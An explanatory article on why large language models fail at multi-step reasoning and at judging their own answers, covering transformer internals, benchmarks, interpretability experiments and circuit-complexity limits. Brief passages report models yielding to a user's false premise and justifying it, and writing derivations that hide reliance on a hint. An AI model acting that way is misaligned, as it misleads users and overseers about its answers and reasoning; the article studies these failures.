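# Why large language models fail at multi-step reasoning and at judging their own answers

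## How language models reason in steps and judge their answers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in the text so far, calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, adds one of them, and repeats the process. Developers train it first on an enormous amount of text, then on examples and rewards that make it behave like an assistant. Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers have trained further to write a long series of intermediate steps before answering. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out well.

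These models' abilities are very uneven. By November 2026, AI systems had contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet models of the same generation still get questions wrong that most adults would find trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 544 easy questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when a family counted only if the model got all four variants right on all four tries, the same five averaged 85.8%, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

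If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer all sixteen questions in a family correctly only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The real figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families. Yet given four tries at each question, the five best models could solve every family, so they are able to answer even the questions they repeatedly get wrong.

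The 85.8% figure does not estimate performance on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five test models had already failed it. The benchmark also measures more than reasoning, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the largest groups of errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped far less with these than with text. Much of the gap therefore comes from misreading images. The rest comes from reasoning, and finding where reasoning goes wrong requires knowing where it happens.

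### From text to the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). A token's hidden state is the list that represents it at a given layer, and a forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers.

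*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each layer reads a token's hidden state, computes something from it and adds the result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. At any depth, the hidden state is therefore the token's original list of numbers plus the sum of what the layers have added so far. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no computing itself, but the layers communicate through it. Layer 40 can read what layer 10 added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it out.

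Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. If x stands for the hidden states that enter a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer computes

y = x + (the sum of its attention heads' outputs on x)

x′ = y + MLP(y)

and passes x′ on. An attention head gives every token up to and including the present one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings over a mixture of what those tokens' hidden states hold. Where to look and what to copy are separate matters, with separate sets of learned numbers behind them. To see what the layers are for, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer that has none. It can only guess the next token from the present one. That is enough to put "Obama" after "Barack", and not for much else.

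After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software then either takes the most likely token or samples, drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Sampling is why the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

### Two places where a step can happen

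Completing the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links the two facts.

A model can carry out both steps inside a single forward pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, arrives at "Austin". They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognisable concept. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and those for "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. Together, the two sets of features favoured "Austin", though the word "Texas" never appeared in the text. To test this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features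 from a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such computation in hidden states, without written steps, is called latent reasoning.

The Dallas result is clean, but it was selected. The researchers estimate that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in the Dallas case, a direct link from Dallas to Austin ran alongside the two-step route. Such links make latent reasoning hard to test. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may get the right answer, the United States, just because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur together.

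With less familiar pairs of facts, models do much worse. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" is a sample question from Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. On two-step questions chosen to make memorised answers unlikely, and with no written steps allowed, GPT-4 got 9.7% right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, or 60% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question as filler. (Gemini's reasoning has no off switch, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflates its scores.)

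A model can also write a step in its text. If it writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, it has produced a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in words. "Texas" is then part of the input, so the next forward pass can use it from the first layer, and only a one-step question remains. This is impossible unless the model writes the word, because a later token can read the hidden states of earlier tokens only at the same depth. A result that forms near the top of the stack is therefore unavailable to the layers below.

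*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these mechanisms, describes the written text as an external memory. Some attention heads seem to specialise in using it. For example, in a counting task, one type of head attends to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5". But the survey also covers experiments in which rows of meaningless dots in place of the steps still helped models solve hard problems. So part of the benefit comes from the additional computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content.

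A model can reason both in its written chain of thought and inside the forward passes that produce it. Each token in the chain comes from a separate forward pass, which can involve a good deal of computation that never appears in the text.

### Stating confidence, checking and revising

A model assesses its own answer the same way it produced it, by generating tokens. This self-assessment covers three different acts, though people often speak of it as one skill.

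A model can state its confidence in words or as a probability. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers, so that about nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence are right. Well-calibrated confidence can still be useless for finding wrong answers. For example, a model that gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated.

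Checking requires more, because the model has to examine a particular answer or step and decide whether it is wrong. To revise, it has to replace the old answer with a new one. A model may find its mistake but be unable to produce a better answer. It may also revise without having found a mistake, which risks replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

None of the three acts is a direct readout of the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other in effect looks up the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It learned this explanation by imitating other explanations, separately from learning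 to add. The example shows that a fluent and sensible account of a calculation can be wrong, though one sum on one small model can't show how common such mismatches are.

Whether a model expresses doubt can depend on the format of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, and it supplied "Pickleball". When a user asked it the question in a chat, where it answers as an assistant, it replied that it could find no definite record of a sports figure by that name. The first training stage rewards a plausible guess, and the later stages teach the assistant to avoid guessing.

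Pressure from a user can also make a model's revisions worse. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models that had the right knowledge gave in to a user's mistaken premise, then wrote a plausible justification for doing so. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes scripted messages for applying this sort of pressure. Some appeal to an authority, and others are bare assertions such as "No, that is still wrong."

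### Sorting the failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on failures like these and divides them into three classes. Fundamental failures occur across many tasks and, according to the survey, usually stem from the architecture. Examples include errors in counting and in combining two facts, and the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned "A is B" can't supply "B is A". Poor working memory is another example. When a value changes several times, earlier values interfere with recall of the latest. Application-specific limitations are failures in a particular domain where people expect competence, such as moral judgement or physics problems. Robustness issues occur when the result changes after a small edit that leaves the task the same, such as reordering multiple-choice options or changing a name in a word problem. The gap in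 Humanity's First Exam would be a robustness issue.

This classification is useful for seeing where failures appear, but it doesn't settle what causes them, although the word "fundamental" suggests that it does. BERT, an older transformer that learned from the words on both sides of a gap, doesn't show the reversal curse, so transformers as such can't be the cause. In most explanations that Song and colleagues cite, the cause is training in one direction only. For counting failures, they list several possible causes, including the way text is split into tokens, the way the model encodes positions, and the mix of training data. The gap between GPT-4's 9.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-fact questions would be hard to explain if the difficulty were simply built in. Much of the survey's evidence comes from GPT-4 and other models up to o3-mini, which newer ones have overtaken. The classes also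 overlap, since Song and colleagues count cognitive biases as fundamental failures that show up as robustness problems.

Two other terms do refer to causes. A structural failure recurs because of how the model is built or trained, not because of chance in sampling. A capability limit is a failure that occurs because the model lacks the knowledge or computation it needs under every condition tested.

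The table below sorts errors differently, by what goes wrong on the way to the answer. The multiplication in the row on uncorrected mistakes is a made-up example.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed combination of facts | The model has both facts and doesn't join them | On Greenblatt's Tesla question, a model names the wrong element, though it can say that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon |
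| Execution slip | The method is right and one operation comes out wrong | A model goes about a long multiplication properly and gets a middle digit wrong, a weak spot that Song and colleagues mention |
| Shortcut | An association replaces the steps | On the Olympics question from Yang and colleagues, a model goes from the actress straight to the United States, without the year |
| Written step that does not drive the answer | The text gives one route and the computation took another | A model that has seen the answer in a hint writes a derivation leading up to it and leaves the hint out, a pattern that Pan and colleagues report |
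| Misplaced confidence | A guess comes out as a fact | Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Batkin sentence from Lindsey and colleagues with "Pickleball" |
| Uncorrected mistake | An error stands and later steps build on it | A model writes 17 × 6 = 112 (it is 102) and carries 112 through to the total |
| Harmful revision | A right answer gives way to a wrong one | A user objects to a correct answer, and the model replaces it |

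A single wrong answer can belong in several rows. The 112 began as a slip and became an uncorrected mistake because no later step corrected it. Right answers can also belong in these rows. The shortcut to the United States gives the correct country, and a derivation written to fit a hint may end in the correct number. A test that scores only final answers will miss both problems. To tell the rows apart, researchers have to change a hidden state or a written step and see whether the answer changes.

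## Experiments that separate the causes of a failure

A wrong answer rarely shows what went wrong. If a model is asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death and names the wrong one, it may not know the age, it may not know the element, or it may know both and fail to connect them. Written steps narrow down the cause but don't fully identify it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a case where Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, calculated a long sum of products and answered 323 instead of 83. It got every product and addition right, but at one point it wrote a minus sign where a plus belonged. The transcript shows where the error occurred, but not why the network wrote a minus sign.

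### Labelling faults from a transcript

The obvious way to diagnose a failure is to read the transcript or have another model read it. *DoVer* (2025), which presents a debugging method for teams of AI agents, describes an early benchmark in which models read the log of a failed run and had to name the step responsible. The best models of the time got fewer than 10% right, though better prompts raised the score noticeably. The answer key is also uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that human labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous and that model judges can be unreliable over long transcripts.

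*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) gives an unusually detailed example of labelling failures by cause. In its benchmark, a model must work out the laws of a simulated world whose physics differs from ours. The model has up to sixteen rounds to release particles and observe their paths, and then submits its law as code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both made five attempts at each of eleven worlds. The submitted law predicted the paths too poorly in 30 of Opus 4.7's 55 runs and in 20 of GPT-5.5's 55. Opus 4.7 then summarised each failed run and used the summary to pick one main cause from the researchers' list of seven.

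| What the model failed to do | Opus 4.7 (failed runs) | GPT-5.5 (failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Handle close approaches between particles in its code | 2 | 8 |
| Design experiments that could tell rival hypotheses apart | 8 | 1 |
| Write code that matched its own description | 5 | 0 |
| Tell a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on warnings from the curve-fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
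| Know when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |

The two models seem to fail for different reasons. GPT-5.5 often misses the right kind of law or writes fragile code, while the failures of Opus 4.7 are more spread out. But these results depend heavily on labelling, because the judge had to choose one cause per run even when several could be true. In one world with three kinds of particle that have different hidden charges, both models failed all five attempts by submitting a law with a single charge for everything. Wiemann and colleagues use this world to illustrate four different rows of the table: the models never settled on the right kind of law, they never placed a probe close to a single source, in two runs a model found the pattern and dismissed it as overfitting, and in one run GPT-5.5 ignored a fitting error that had stopped shrinking.

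The judge was supposed to choose the ability that would most plausibly have changed the outcome, so each label is a prediction about an experiment that nobody ran. Wiemann and colleagues warn against treating the labels as exclusive and point out that the judge was one of the two models under study.

Some of the labels would be easy to test. In a world with a simple electrical force, four of the five GPT-5.5 runs found the right formula, but their code failed when a particle passed through the centre. One could fix that part of the code without changing the formula, then rerun the evaluation. The benchmark that *DoVer* examines defines a decisive error in the same way, as a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Causal tests make the correction and observe the result instead of guessing it.

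### Matched conditions

The simplest causal test is to run the same model under two conditions that differ in one factor. The difference in accuracy is the effect of that factor.

DiscoverPhysics measures how much a model gains from choosing its own experiments by comparing the usual version of the task with a randomised one, in which the software chooses where the particles start. The model still sees the results and proposes laws as usual. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own choices, while the open-weight models did about equally well either way. This comparison is firmer evidence than the labels about which models design useful experiments, but it gives an average and can't explain a particular run.

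Matched questions can also separate missing knowledge from a failure to combine facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two open models questions that chain two to four facts, and also asked for each fact on its own. Llama 3 8B failed 2,214 of the chained questions. In 1,294 of those cases (58%), it got every individual fact right, so missing knowledge doesn't explain those failures. For GPT-J-6B, an older model, the share was 34%.

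Other experiments of this type fill a model's history with correct or incorrect earlier steps, or move the same mistake from the model's own message into the user's. Changing only one thing at a time is difficult. A chained question is longer than a single-fact question and worded differently, and either difference could affect the answer. Sampling also adds noise, so a difference between two single answers is very weak evidence that the change had an effect.

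### Supplying the intermediate result

If a task has two steps, researchers can put the correct result of step 1 in the prompt, a wrong result, or none, and see how the model does with the rest.

Take an invented example. On its own, step 1 succeeds 45% of the time. When the prompt contains the correct result of step 1, the final answer is right 90% of the time, and with a wrong result it is right 5% of the time. If the model simply does step 1 and then uses whatever it got, its accuracy on the whole task should be

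P(final right) = P(step 1 right) × P(final right, given step 1 right) + P(step 1 wrong) × P(final right, given step 1 wrong)

= 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.43

The model then attempts the whole task without help. If it scores 40%, step 1 is the problem, because the model does about as well as its success rate on step 1 allows and improving step 2 could add little. If it scores 20%, the model does much better on the steps separately than together, so the problem is in combining them. Either the model doesn't carry out step 1 properly when it is part of a larger task, or it does but then fails to use the result. With the other numbers unchanged, step 1 would have to succeed only about 18% of the time to produce a score of 20%.

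With 200 questions, chance can move a score near 40% by about seven points in either direction, so a score of 40% fits the prediction but 20% doesn't. The 90% is an average over all questions, so the model might do worse at step 2 on the questions where it gets step 1 right. But even if all the step 2 failures fell on those questions, the final score would be at least 35%.

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) applied this three-way scheme on a large scale in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*. They studied multimodal models, which take in images and video as well as text, so their results concern seeing as well as reasoning. They split ten tasks, such as adding up dice or finding the cause of an event in traffic, into 46 smaller ones and specified how these depend on one another. Human raters supplied the correct answers. Most of the wrong answers were random but plausible, such as a number off by one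 or two when the true count was five. They then tested twelve models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on more than 33,000 questions.

They call accuracy without help natural capability (NC), accuracy with correct earlier results intrinsic capability (IC), and accuracy with wrong ones resilience capability (RC). The error rate then splits into two parts:

1 − NC = (IC − NC) + (1 − IC)

The first part disappears when the model gets the correct earlier results, so Hu and colleagues attribute it to earlier steps. The second part remains. The averages over the twelve models, for the smaller tasks that depend on others, were:

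| Type of task | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with correct earlier results | Share of errors that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive (counting, arithmetic, causes, planning) | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

Models do worst on the cognitive tasks without help, but when they are given correct inputs, these tasks become their second best, ahead of the spatial and temporal tasks, where most of the errors remain.

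This interpretation assumes that the researchers have listed the right dependencies and that the same list fits every model. It also assumes that reading a result in the prompt is equivalent to having worked it out. Hu and colleagues say they make this last assumption because they know of no faithful way to observe what a model has concluded about a sub-question.

Giving the models wrong earlier results lowered the scores of all twelve on perception and spatial tasks, but raised the scores of ten of them on cognitive tasks. The errors themselves are unlikely to have helped, so the prompt must have supplied something else, probably an outline of the steps to take. Part of the rise from 0.41 to 0.72 may come from this outline. Comparing correct results with wrong ones would hold the outline constant, but the images also differed. When a correct result concerned a place in the image, the researchers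 also drew a box or path on the image, which they never did for wrong results.

A supplied result can also give away too much of the task. In the dice task, the earlier results include the number of dots on each top face, so the model only has to do an addition. Success then shows that the model can add, but not whether it can do the whole task.

To find out which earlier result matters most, Hu and colleagues supply one at a time and calculate the share of failures that this fixes:

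S = (P(right with this one supplied) − P(right with none)) / (1 − P(right with none))

In one task, supplying a single result raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so S = 0.38 / 0.73 ≈ 0.52. On average, supplying the most useful result gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. That result was rarely the one that models found hardest on its own, so testing each step separately to find the weakest is a poor way to choose what to fix.

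### Ablation

The tests so far change what the model reads. To find which part of the network is responsible for an answer, researchers have to change the computation itself. Ablation removes or silences one component. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, do this by setting the output of an attention head to zero, so that it adds nothing to the hidden state. They measure

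ablation effect = p(answer) − p(answer with the component set to zero)

If an answer has a probability of 0.70 normally and 0.20 with the head silenced, the effect is 0.50, and the head was raising the probability of that answer. A negative effect means the head was lowering it, and Li and colleagues found heads whose removal made the correct next token more likely.

Damage almost anywhere in a network can lower accuracy, so experiments that remove specific parts need a control. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) compares removing selected attention heads with removing the same number of random ones, and removing the selected heads generally has a larger effect. But accuracy can also fall for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. In some of these runs, the model kept producing text that looked like reasoning and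 never reached the words "The answer is". A score based on final answers can't distinguish this failure from an inability to do the arithmetic.

Zero may also be an output that the head never produces in normal use. If so, later layers receive a hidden state unlike any in training, and part of the drop in accuracy comes from their response to it. Some researchers replace the head's output with its average instead of zero. This disrupts later layers less, but the average can also be an output that no real input produces.

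Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because others make up for its loss. In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues studied wrongly written signs in five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the written sign's lead, which is its score minus the opposite sign's score, before the model turns scores into probabilities. Removing the sign signal from any one layer had almost no effect, except in the last layers of Llama 3.3 70B. In that model, removing the contributions of five layers together cut the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 points on one task and 7.09 on another, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers did. Other layers compensated even more in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Silencing the fifteen layers that contributed most lowered the lead by only 1.34 points, out of a typical 17.8.

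### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run, instead of silencing it. The version that Liu and colleagues use has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original question, and the researchers record the probability of the correct answer, P_clean.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the question's subject, such as a person's name.
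3. In the patched run, the model processes the original question again, but at one token and one layer the researchers insert the state from the corrupted run. They record the new probability, P_patched.

The patching effect is P_clean − P_patched. If patching a state lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.30, the effect is 0.50, and the answer depended on that state. Repeating this for each token and layer produces a map of the states the answer depends on.

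One can also patch in the other direction, by inserting a clean state into the corrupted run to see whether the correct answer comes back. The usual measure is the share of the lost probability that returns:

recovery = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that such scores can fall outside that range. Restoring an answer shows that the state carries enough information to repair the run, while damaging one shows only that the run depended on the state.

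Patching in opposite directions can give very different results. When Agarwal and colleagues inserted an average state from correct solutions into runs with a wrong sign, they repaired almost nothing. When they inserted the state from wrong solutions into correct runs, they broke 79 of 107 answers in Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and none of 130 in Llama 3.3 70B. Patching can also test timing. Pan and colleagues describe work in which copying a later layer's state back into an earlier layer fixed some failed two-fact questions.

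A patched state can be unnatural even if both of its sources are natural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If all natural states lie within a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common intervention methods. Many are harmless because the difference does not affect later layers. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs never activate, so the experiment can produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

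To test whether an intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers knew which interventions relied on them. One popular method searches automatically for the most effective direction to patch. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of this method's successes on a task of choosing between "he" and "she" relied mainly on those pathways. On this task, the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones, so distance from natural states did not reveal them.

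The problem seems rarer in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% did on a grammar task when the search excluded the directions most likely to be genuine. This check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. One successful patch is therefore weak support for an explanation. The support is much stronger if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and both results hold on new examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends this combination.

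### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from a model's hidden states, such as whether its answer will be correct. If the probe works on new examples, the information is present. Whether the model uses it is a separate question, which researchers can test by steering, adding a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

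*ChainSearch* (2026) reports an attempt to improve reasoning by steering, which shifts a model's hidden state along a chosen direction, in this case directions associated with correct answers. When the researchers steered all 22 attention heads along directions found by a probe, 3 outcomes improved and 7 got worse. Even a direction trained to make correct final answers more likely brought no consistent gain.

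When steering changes an answer, the cause may be the disturbance itself rather than the chosen direction. The control is to add a random direction r of the same size instead, giving h + αr. Agarwal and colleagues identified a direction associated with writing a minus sign and subtracted it where a model had wrongly written one. On a calculus task, subtracting it at the highest strength changed the sign in 21 of 26 cases for Llama 3.3 70B and 69 of 91 for Mistral-Small. Random directions of equal size changed the sign in 1 of 923 cases across the whole experiment, so the effect clearly comes from the chosen direction.

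The researchers also steered correct answers. On the task with long sums of products, the same change broke 131 of the 138 minus signs that Llama had written correctly, and none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction represents "minus" whether or not a minus is correct, but it would have looked like the source of the errors if the researchers had tested only wrong answers.

A model may use a signal even if steering that signal rarely changes its output. Phi-4 settles on its sign in the last quarter of its layers, like the other four models, yet steering changed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs on the sums and 4 of 108 on the calculus task. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the chosen sign's large lead and to the many layers that write the same sign. The result in *ChainSearch* is similarly ambiguous. The model may not use the directions the researchers found, or it may hold the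 same information in many places.

### Changing the training data

To test whether a failure comes from training, researchers can fine-tune (further train) two copies of a model on data that differ in one ingredient. The ingredient's effect is the accuracy of the copy trained with it minus that of the copy trained without it. Both copies need the same amount of training, or the extra training could explain the gain.

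The clearest examples in Pan and colleagues' survey apply this logic to models trained from scratch. Researchers varied the training data's ratio of single facts to conclusions that combine them. Models trained on a higher proportion of these conclusions moved sooner from memorising answers to using a general method for combining facts. Other work in the survey found that ordinary text often contains too few such conclusions for this to happen, and that adding artificial ones can make up the shortage.

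Such an experiment shows that an ingredient can produce an ability, but not that every model without the ability lacked that ingredient, since a different change to the data might have worked as well. When an existing model is fine-tuned, the gain may come from a new ability or from better use of an old one. One way to find out is to try other prompts on the original model. If one of them brings the same improvement, the model already had the ability before fine-tuning.

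## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Experiments test only particular models, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible setting of a network's weights, and so show whether any model of the same kind could succeed where those failed. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) contains the best-known proof of this sort. It proves a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single forward pass by comparing the transformer to a circuit.

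### The limit on a single pass

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that turns input bits into an output bit. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so depth measures how many operations must happen one after another. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and study how size and depth grow with n.

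TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same as the number of inputs, n, grows. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of n. The gates include threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are 1. NC1 has the same limit on the number of gates, but each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to log₂ n, which is about 10 for a thousand inputs and 20 for a million. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

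Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes only functions in TC0, provided that each number inside it has at most on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length. This precision is enough for a hidden state to point to any position in the input.

Such proofs work by building a small circuit for each part of a layer and joining the circuits together, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The difficult part is attention, which averages over all n tokens, but threshold gates can add up n numbers in constant depth. If one layer needs depth c, then L layers need depth cL, and a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

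Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that the limit still holds at levels of precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism rather than to limited precision. A transformer processes all its input tokens at once, which makes it efficient to train on a huge scale. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

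### Five objects and a list of swaps

Five objects, A to E, sit in a row, and the task is to find their final order after a list of instructions such as "swap positions 1 and 2". Theorists call the general version, where each instruction can be any reordering, the word problem for permutations of five items. The problem is still hard when every instruction is a swap, because any reordering of five objects takes at most four swaps.

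The obvious method applies the instructions one at a time and remembers only the current order. A faster method repeatedly combines all neighbouring pairs of instructions at once, halving the list each round, so a thousand instructions shrink to one in ten rounds. Each pair combines into a single reordering, and there are only 120 reorderings of five objects, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every combination. Because each round has a fixed depth and halves the list, the problem is in NC1.

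Putting the swap problem in TC0 would require solving it in a number of rounds that doesn't grow with the input. Some problems can be solved this way because only a count matters. For parity, the question of whether a list has an odd number of 1s, threshold gates can count the 1s. (Pan and colleagues mistakenly give parity as an example of what constant depth can't solve.) Counting isn't enough for the swap problem, because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABCDE into BCADE, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE.

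This dependence on order makes the problem powerful enough to express logic. Suppose a list runs a, b, a, b, where swap a (positions 1 and 2) is included only if condition X is true, and swap b (positions 2 and 3) only if condition Y is true. If X is false, only the two b's can remain, and they cancel out, as the two a's do if Y is false. The objects therefore end up as CABDE only if X and Y are both true, and otherwise return to their original order.

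David Barrington used this trick in 1989 to show that a list of reorderings can simulate any circuit in NC1. Each extra level of depth makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4^d instructions. When d grows like log n, 4^d grows only as a power of n. The trick needs at least five objects. With four or fewer, repeated cancelling eventually leaves every object in its original place, and the tracking problem is in TC0.

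A constant-depth threshold circuit that tracks the five objects could therefore be used to solve every problem in NC1, and the class of problems such circuits can solve would equal NC1. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through lists of every length in one pass. In that case, the number of sequential operations has to grow with the length of the list, but it can grow more slowly than the list.

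### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

Nobody seems to have proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. NC1 lies inside P, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have settled that question too. In October, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) still treated the difference between TC0 and NC1 as a conjecture in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*.

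AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not that TC0 differs from NC1. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results as of 7 October, includes the Unique Games Conjecture and a new bound for circuits of depth three, but has no such separation among its titles. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explained on the blog Computational Complexity, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. Such separations may be a long way off. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), there is still no proof that any explicit function needs more than a linear number of gates in a circuit of logarithmic depth.

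One limit on transformers doesn't depend on the conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, is outside the most strictly defined version of TC0. Later work placed transformers inside that version, so no transformer of fixed depth can compute the permanent exactly for tables of every size in one pass. But nobody knows an efficient way to compute it on an ordinary computer either, so this limit has little bearing on everyday reasoning.

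### Looking up one list through another

Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou found a different kind of limit in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). Their argument doesn't rely on any conjecture, but it applies to a single attention layer.

Suppose a prompt lists the tutor of each of n students and then the office of each of n tutors, and asks for the office of Ann's tutor. This is function composition, in which the output of one function is the input to another. Now suppose two people hold one list each and can't talk to each other. Both know the question is about Ann, and each may send one message to a third person, who has to answer. The person with the office list doesn't know who Ann's tutor is, so their message has to convey the whole list, which has n entries of log₂ n bits each, or n log₂ n bits in total.

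A single attention layer is in much the same position. The last token gathers information from both lists at once, before either has influenced the other. From each list, an attention head collects a weighted sum of d numbers plus the total of the weights. With H heads and p bits per number, the layer must therefore get some cases wrong if

H × (d + 1) × p < n log₂ n

For a layer of about GPT-3's dimensions (96 heads that each return 128 numbers, at 16 bits), the left side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The inequality holds only once each list has about 14,000 entries, far more than the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could read.

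A second layer can avoid the problem, because the first can find Ann's tutor and the second can use the tutor's name to find the office. The argument is also limited to lists in the prompt. When a model connects Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, the facts are in its weights, where training could in principle have stored the combined answer. So the theorem doesn't explain why models fail at such questions, even though the task looks the same.

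### What written steps and extra layers add

A chain of thought avoids the TC0 limit by spreading the work over many passes. In the swap problem, the model can write the current order after each instruction. The next pass then only has to apply one instruction to that order, which a fixed number of layers can do for lists of any length.

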